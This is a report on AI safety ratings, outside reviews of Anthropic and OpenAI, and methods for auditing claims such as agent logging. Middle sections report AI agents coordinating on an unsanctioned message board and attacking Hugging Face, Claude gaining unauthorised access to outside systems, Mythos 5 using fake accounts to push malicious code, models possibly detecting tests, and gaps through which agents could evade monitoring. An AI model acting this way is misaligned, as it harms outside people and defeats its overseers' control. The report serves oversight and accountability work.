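| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
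| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The "existential safety" domain, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, has four indicators. Information sharing has ten, but the two domains count equally. If the experts weighted indicators evenly within each domain, one indicator on existential safety moved the overall score 2.5 times as much as one on information sharing.

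The main weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it cannot verify what companies tell it or publish, and "must assume official reports are truthful". The institute also left out the protection of model weights, a control it calls critical, because companies rarely disclose enough to grade. A company could therefore top the index while guarding its weights poorly.

OpenAI's C grade does not reflect the year's best-known failure of control, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, after the cut-off date for evidence.

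### Would different weights change the order?

Anyone can test part of this by changing the weights. The institute uses the American grade scale, on which a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and so on. Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The table below shows the averages for the top three companies when one domain at a time is left out.

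| Domain left out | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Risk assessment | 2.60 | 2.06 | 1.88 |
| Current harms | 2.52 | 2.12 | 1.94 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.52 | 2.06 | 1.94 |
| Existential safety | 2.80 | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| Governance | 2.46 | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| Information sharing | 2.40 | 1.98 | 1.80 |

The order of the three companies never changes, and no set of weights could reverse it with these letter grades, because Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's.

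The averages in the first row are lower than the published scores of 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 because the institute seems to round down when it turns a score into a letter. OpenAI's 2.28 becomes a C, since a C+ starts at 2.3, and converting that C back into a number gives 2.0. Each domain score can lose a few tenths of a point in the same way.

Removing any one domain would still leave OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind, even though the letter grades hide the exact domain scores. OpenAI's published overall score is 0.27 higher, or about 1.6 points summed over six domains, and the letter grades limit its lead in any single domain to 0.7. The letters do hide OpenAI's lead in risk assessment. All three leaders have a C+ there, but the institute says OpenAI came first, so a reader who cared only about testing for dangerous capabilities would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

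The ranking is more sensitive to who did the grading. If all seven experts had graded every domain, just two of them could have moved Google DeepMind above OpenAI by each raising its grade a full letter in every domain. Fewer than seven graded some domains, so each grade counted for more there. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts disagreed by that much.

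Further down, even the arithmetic is fragile. Z.ai beats Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 on the published scores, but on the letters Alibaba comes out ahead, 0.68 to 0.57. OpenAI's fall from C+ in the previous edition to C in this one is almost as delicate, because it missed a C+ by 0.02. (One paragraph of the institute's own document still gives it a C+.)

### What the other ratings measure

Four other schemes cover some of the same companies, but they answer different questions.

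The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company discloses about its main model, from the training data to the effects on users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. IBM scored 95, and the average was about 41.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers products and gives no overall score. Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, including how users can stop the agent and whether anyone outside the developer has tested it. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They used "None found" when they had seen no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent, a distinction that a letter grade loses.

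SaferAI scores only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers more broadly what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman announced that he had rebuilt AI Lab Watch from scratch.

| Rating | Subject | Evidence | Latest version | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
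| AI Safety Index | Safety practices of 9 companies | Public material, benchmarks, survey | July 2026 | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure by 13 companies | Companies' own reports, or researchers' searches for 6 of them | December 2025 | Researchers at Stanford and other universities |
| AI Agent Index | Documentation of 30 agents | Public information, corrections from developers | February 2026, with evidence to the end of 2025 | Researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities |
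| SaferAI ratings | Promises in safety frameworks | The frameworks alone | July 2026 | SaferAI, a non-profit |
| AI Lab Watch | Efforts to avert catastrophic risks | Public information | September 2025 | Stein-Perlman, who launched it without funding |

A company can do well on one rating and badly on another without either being wrong, because the ratings cover different subjects. DeepSeek gets an F on the Safety Index but is in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI on the transparency index. IBM came first on the transparency index but isn't included in the Safety Index.

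Some raters have ties to companies they rate. SaferAI has ties to G42, and Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The index team says it had finished the scores by then, that he had no further part in the project, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Both raters disclosed these ties, so readers can allow for them. Readers of any other rating have reason to ask who funds the work and whether the rated companies pay for it.

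### When ratings agree

Anthropic comes first and OpenAI second on both the Safety Index and SaferAI's list. The two teams aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence for this ranking than agreement between independent teams would be.

For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although its own experts did the grading. For existential safety, it used AI Lab Watch's tracking of companies' safety research and added newer work and companies that the site doesn't cover. Stelling and colleagues, who wrote SaferAI's study, also cite AI Lab Watch as their source for one of xAI's lapses.

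Without the two domains that use borrowed material, Anthropic averages 2.83, OpenAI 2.25 and Google DeepMind 2.18. So the order doesn't depend on the borrowing, though OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears.

More fundamentally, all five schemes rely heavily on what companies publish. Suppose two raters each have a 20% chance of wrongly crediting a company with a control. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. If their errors all come from reading the same inaccurate web pages, both will be wrong 20% of the time, and adding a third rater who reads those pages won't help. This is similar to citation laundering, except that the raters have all checked the original source and the source itself is inaccurate.

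Disagreement between ratings can be more useful than agreement, because readers can usually look up the cause. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, and that the other ratings also count published research, the documents that accompany models, and similar material. SaferAI's comparison is therefore more useful for finding out what Meta has promised, and AI Lab Watch's for what it has published.

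Ratings that test the models themselves avoid most of this shared dependence on company documents. Two were new at the start of December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, even when users try common tricks to get around refusals, while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another, which showed large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents. Tests like these can contradict a company's account of its model, but they can't show whether the company monitors its staff's use of unreleased models or would hold one back.

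### Paperwork, viewpoint and false precision

Critics say that ratings reward companies for producing documents. The transparency index is designed to measure documents, so it is open to this criticism. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and concluded that scores depend a good deal on how much effort companies put in. Companies with more to show may also be more willing to fill in the forms. On the Safety Index, answering the institute's survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators.

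The raters have two replies. Stelling and colleagues argue that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly, so leaving one out of the document is itself a fault. The Future of Life Institute can point to the parts of its index that do consider conduct. For example, its experts marked Meta down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars people from criticising the company, even though Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper.

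Both replies have some merit, but the grades also give the criticism some support. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a C- on current harms, the domain that relies most on test results and real incidents, while Meta earned a D-. Meta still finished well ahead of both overall because it did better in the other domains, several of which depend on published policies. The criticism matters less at the top of the ranking, where Anthropic leads both overall and on current harms.

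A second complaint is that the graders think alike. Axios notes that several of the seven experts are prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, the advocacy group that publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Such an endorsement is more a policy position than a safety practice. The institute replies that it chose experts who are knowledgeable, have no conflicts of interest and come from several parts of the world, but it accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements.

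A shared viewpoint probably affects the harshness of the grades more than the order. If someone who thinks existential risk is overblown ignores that domain, the top three companies keep their places and their scores rise. That person has good reason to doubt that the top company deserves only a C+, but much less reason to doubt that it is the best of the nine on these measures.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, whose weights anyone can download, because customers add the safety controls that suit them. This is a fair point about some indicators, since a developer can hardly stop people from removing safeguards from a model that runs on their own computers. But it doesn't explain most of Mistral's result. A company with open models can still adopt a whistleblowing policy, answer a survey or publish a safety framework. Mistral promised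 at the Seoul summit that it would publish a framework, but hadn't done so.

The third criticism is that the Safety Index's letter grades are imprecise. An F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7, so xAI, at 0.65, gets the same grade as Mistral, which scored half as much. Readers also can't tell from a C whether the experts agreed or split between a B and a D. The institute publishes decimal scores too, but these suggest precision without indicating how uncertain they are.

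Stein-Perlman is unusually open about this problem. When he launched his new scorecard, he wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and said he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, then, it had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing the information they convey. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but got no answer in that discussion. The numbers help a reader find the entries where companies differ most, but the text of those entries is better evidence than the percentage.

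### Do companies change after a bad grade?

The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The best evidence that such pressure can work comes from the transparency index. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. The following year they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average score rose to 58, and every company that appeared in both editions disclosed new information, on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators.

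By 2025 the average had fallen back to about 41. Part of the drop came from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators and added companies, such as xAI, that scored very low. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top.

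The evidence is weaker for the Safety Index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and said participation had grown since the early days. He has an interest in saying so, and participation has not grown lately. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, compared with five of nine in July, when xAI stopped answering.

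Between the previous summer's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the latest one, scores rose for six of the seven companies rated in both. Google DeepMind went from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Over the same year, however, California's law on safety frameworks took effect and European enforcement drew closer, so companies had other reasons to publish more. The indicators and the panel also changed slightly. The leading developers weakened their promises to pause, and the experts found that companies still lacked measurable risk thresholds, as in earlier editions. Ratings seem able to get companies to disclose more, at least for a while, but there is little sign that they get companies to accept limits that would cost them money.

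### Decisions a rating can inform

A rating is most useful for working out what to ask a developer. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence its experts saw on each company, so a buyer can read that instead of the letter grade. According to the institute, it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. A bank about to sign a large contract with Google can ask its account manager for a written answer to that question.

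Wide gaps in ratings can help buyers make a shortlist. Anthropic scores higher than Mistral in all six domains, so a procurement team could reasonably ask Mistral for much more documentation before approving the company. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is too small to decide a purchase.

Policymakers can learn most from what all or nearly all the companies lack, because those findings don't depend on how the ratings are weighted or on small differences between grades. The experts found that none of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the AI's help. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. A legislator could use either finding to decide what a law should require.

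Ratings of companies don't show whether a product is safe for a particular use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how individual models perform in production. A company can also rank first and still have serious problems. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the panel that ranked Anthropic first also criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

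A developer's grade is least informative when another company has built the product. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but that only four came with a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. If a hospital buys a scheduling agent that a supplier built on Anthropic's Claude, it can't learn from Anthropic's C+ which patient records the agent can open or whether anyone logs what it does, and has to get those answers from the supplier.

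## What outside reviewers with inside access have found

Ratings can't be better than the public evidence behind them. Since 2025, a few developers have also let outsiders read internal documents, interview staff or work in their offices, usually in return for some control over what the outsiders publish. Much of what these reviews have found comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low, but has disputed much of Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

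### Low risk, but for a different reason

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment (models acting against the company's intentions) was low. One was that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others were that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

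Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

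The reviewers' best guess was that the risk really was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. A "low" rating is weak evidence of low risk if the assessment would probably have produced it even when the risk was higher.

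The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that judgement without seeing the examples, but it deserves some weight because Anthropic could have blocked it but didn't.

METR's reasons are more informative about Anthropic's controls than its verdict is, because the risk can be low even when the controls are weak. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 1% chance of being capable of it, and a 50% chance of getting past the controls. If these chances are independent, the risk is one in 2,000, and METR could fairly agree that it is low even though the controls stop only half of all attempts. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable, the risk rises to one in 40 with the same controls.

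### The same problem in May

METR (2026) had already found the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report sound but weakly supported. Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey on how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

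METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It recommends reading the first. Publishing both helps because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method will probably use that method again, and the next answer may be wrong. If METR had published only the second version, readers would have seen a tidier argument and had less reason to doubt the next argument.

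### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR got much deeper access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

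Anthropic said in its public report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the internal version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording would fit 1.3 as well as 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

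Readers can't check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion on it would be especially useful.

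In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had described a better standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. She also thinks companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify cleanly, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. The November assessment falls well short of her standard, though the redactions were Anthropic's choice.

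### An incident that surfaced during preparation

Giving outside reviewers inside access can uncover a problem before they have read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, as Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

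Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Its July disclosure was honest as far as anyone knows, but it was incomplete. Having to hand over the records forced someone to work out which ones existed.

### Inside OpenAI

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the July attack on Hugging Face. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI could redact the account, but METR said the redactions removed nothing important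 to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

Evaluators from METR and Redwood estimated that OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents could cover 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the company's strongest models (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked this.

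| Subject | Reviewers | What they could see | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic | Three METR researchers | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | METR staff | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the best evidence |
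| Attack on Hugging Face | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Agent data, over six days at OpenAI | Could redact; METR flagged omissions that mattered |
| OpenAI's monitoring | One each from METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and staff, over three weeks | Redacted details of a flaw |

### What government testers examine

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also have access that the public doesn't, but they mainly examine models, not the companies that build them. They test what a new model can do, for example in a cyberattack, and in some cases how easily a user can get past its safeguards.

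The public often learns the results from the developer. OpenAI's own system card, for example, includes both the UK institute's ten-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex and the US center's observation that the model kept producing new results for tens of hours. A short passage in a system card is better than no disclosure, but it gives readers much less information than the testers' full report would.

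The UK institute also publishes some findings itself. On 4 August 2026 it reported a test in which it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic recounts in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

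This is valuable evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves, but it provides almost none about Anthropic's controls. The testers ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the incident doesn't show whether those safeguards work. Any weak control the incident exposed was the institute's, because the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on. That was its normal practice at the time but no longer is.

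Even a test with every safeguard switched on would cover only the safeguards deployed with the model. It wouldn't show how many employees can copy the weights, whether anyone monitors the agents that staff use internally, or who can overrule a decision to delay a release. To find out, an auditor would have to check access records and talk to staff, but wouldn't need to query the model.

Good results can also be hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models detected the test. If the second is right, their good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how they behave in real use.

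### Access on the company's terms

All the METR reviews depended on a developer's permission, and the terms have been changing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

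That improves on the terms of the misalignment review. But for the November assessment, METR reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than a few narrow categories. The work may have started under an older agreement. A review's own redaction statement is a better guide to its terms than the company's general announcement.

Anthropic withholds some information because it would help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that thinks AI development is already moving too fast. The argument is much weaker for facts about controls, because a rival would gain little from learning how many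 incidents a monitor had missed.

Developers also decide what the reviewers examine. The Hugging Face investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) assessed the system as it stood on 21 July and didn't evaluate changes then under way. A narrow scope makes a short review possible, and six days would not have been nearly enough time to examine 80 incidents. But a thorough report on one incident can't establish what happened in the others.

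The developer also chooses the reviewer. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in it and not depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that it acknowledged when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that one client's fees may not sway it much, but it still has an incentive to please Anthropic.

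*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to decline the audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

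The objection about independence looks weaker since METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, a month after Gyges wrote. Staffing is a more serious problem. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 670 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched. Reviewers therefore have to rely on automated searches, and one such search missed the fourth incident. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

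Gyges is also right that METR lacks authority. METR can publish a criticism, but it can't make Anthropic fix its monitoring or hold back a model. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove those inspectors after a bad report, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time unless a law required it to let auditors in.

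Companies can also decline to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, through a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The other five companies in the AI Safety Index did not take part. They include Mistral and DeepSeek, which got the index's two lowest scores, so the companies outsiders know least about have also had the least scrutiny of this kind.

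## What it would take to verify a claim

Before testing anything, an auditor needs a claim specific enough to be proved false and a list of the systems it covers. Without both, even an auditor with full access can't verify the claim. Suppose a bank says, "We log every production agent", meaning every AI agent that does real work for staff or customers, and its inventory lists 400 of them.

### Restate the claim so that it could be false

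The bank could defend its current claim against almost any finding. If an auditor found an agent without a log, the bank could call it a pilot. If a log showed only half of what an agent had done, the bank could say it never promised to record everything.

A testable claim might read: "On 1 March 2027, every AI agent that can move money, send a message or change a customer record writes each of those actions to a central log within one minute, under its own identity. This includes agents that suppliers run for us. Nobody who operates an agent can edit its log entries." One agent that breaks these conditions would prove the claim false.

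The bank and the auditor also need to settle borderline cases in writing before the test. For example, they could agree to count it as a failure if the log goes down for ten minutes while the agents keep working, or they could agree to allow short outages. Either rule may be reasonable, but a rule that the bank proposes after seeing the results is worth very little.

### Compare the inventory with a second list

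The team that runs the logging often also keeps the list of agents. An agent the team doesn't know about will then be missing from both the log and the list, so a check based on that list won't find it.

To estimate how many agents are missing from the bank's inventory, the auditor needs to compare it with a second list from a different source, such as invoices from model suppliers, access keys the IT department has issued, or network traffic records. Suppose the auditor picks 100 agents at random from the network traffic and finds 70 of them in the inventory, which lists 400. The inventory then seems to cover about 70% of the bank's agents, so the true total is around 400 ÷ 0.7, or 571, and about 171 are missing.

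This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that an agent's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. An agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop may well be on neither, and such agents make the estimate of the total too low.

### Choose what to sample

If software can check all 400 agents, the auditor should check all of them. Sampling is for tests that take a person an hour or two each. The auditor has to draw the sample, and should keep the names of the chosen agents secret until the test begins.

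If a share *p* of the listed agents would fail, the chance that *n* agents drawn at random all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% failure rate and 59 agents, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. So if 59 agents all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the listed agents fail. Stricter conclusions need much bigger samples:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Agents that must all pass |
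|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are for long lists, and a short list needs somewhat fewer.

Fifty-nine passes don't prove that the bank logs every agent, because up to 19 of the 400 could still have no log. A sample can disprove a claim about every agent but can't confirm it. The bank could say at most that it logs more than 95% of the agents on its list.

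The agents missing from the list are a bigger problem. If the inventory omits 30% of all agents and none of those have logs, the true failure rate could be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 33%. A larger sample would barely help, because the rate could still be 30% even if all 400 listed agents passed. An auditor with extra time would therefore learn more by looking for unlisted agents than by testing more of the listed ones.

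Random sampling also gives an agent that books meeting rooms the same weight as one that makes payments. If 12 of the 400 agents can move money, a random sample of 59 would miss all 12 about one time in seven. Testing all 12 and sampling from the rest makes more sense.

### Test the control while it is running

An auditor can confirm that a log exists by looking at the logging dashboard. To test whether it works, the auditor can have each sampled agent take a few harmless actions, such as creating and deleting a dummy customer record, and then look for them in the log. The auditor can also compare the log with the database's own change history.

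The auditor should also try to make the log fail, for example by cutting an agent's connection to it, running the agent under a developer's borrowed identity, or trying to delete an entry with the agent operator's permissions. The bank shouldn't know the day or the actions in advance, because its staff could repair the chosen agents first. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent a company from observing or influencing an auditor's tests, partly so that the company can't train its systems to pass them.

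### Make it safe for the auditor to report a failure

The best evidence on how to stop auditors from being lenient with the companies that choose and pay them comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state requires heavily polluting factories to submit an outside audit every year.

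The existing system had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could remove those who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so presumably some auditors never took the readings they reported.

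The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system, and the other half got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant no longer controlled their pay.
3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
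4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also ran backchecks at plants in the old system, without telling the auditors, and found that the audits there were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

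The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems, they found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant couldn't choose or pay it and someone might check its work. Reports therefore improved not only because the new system attracted more honest auditors.

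### What carries over from factories to AI

The conflict of interest is the same, so the remedy should help wherever a second auditor can remeasure what an AI auditor measured. To check logging, for example, a second team could retest 12 of the bank's 59 agents a few days later, and the first auditor's fee could depend on how closely the results matched.

Other claims are much harder to recheck. Gujarat's auditors and backcheckers used the same instruments to measure the same pollutants, and compared the readings with a fixed legal limit. Two competent teams checking whether a model would deceive its developer, however, might use different tests and honestly disagree. An accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for guessing what the second team would say. Some AI systems also change so quickly that a repeat test ten days later would examine a different system.

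Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because there were dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. It would also be harder for frontier AI developers because only a few organisations can assess one, and some of them may have worked for it already. Random assignment would be more practical for audits of the many ordinary companies that use AI.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator had power over the plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them. Accurate reports would probably have changed much less if the regulator had never acted.

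Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. They also tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. A policymaker who copies only the cheapest part, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result, can't count on the same effect.

### Publish the result, then repeat the check

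An auditor who checks whether a bank logs its AI agents should report the details. For example, the auditor might report that on 1 March 2027, 59 agents drawn at random from the bank's list of 400 all passed the logging check, and that the list probably omits about 30% of the bank's agents. Readers would learn almost nothing from "An independent audit confirmed that the bank logs its AI agents." The report should also name whoever chose and paid the auditor, and list anything the auditor asked to see but couldn't.

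Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit report before publication but not influence its conclusions. The public could get a redacted version, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance, but a list of agents can change much faster. If the bank adds ten agents a week, after six months about 260 of its 660 listed agents, or 39%, will be too new to have been in the original sample. Automatically testing each new agent before it goes live would solve most of this problem.

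### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

A claim by a frontier developer, such as "We monitor all internal use of our most capable model", is much harder to check than the bank's. The developer may have dozens of model versions and could hide one.

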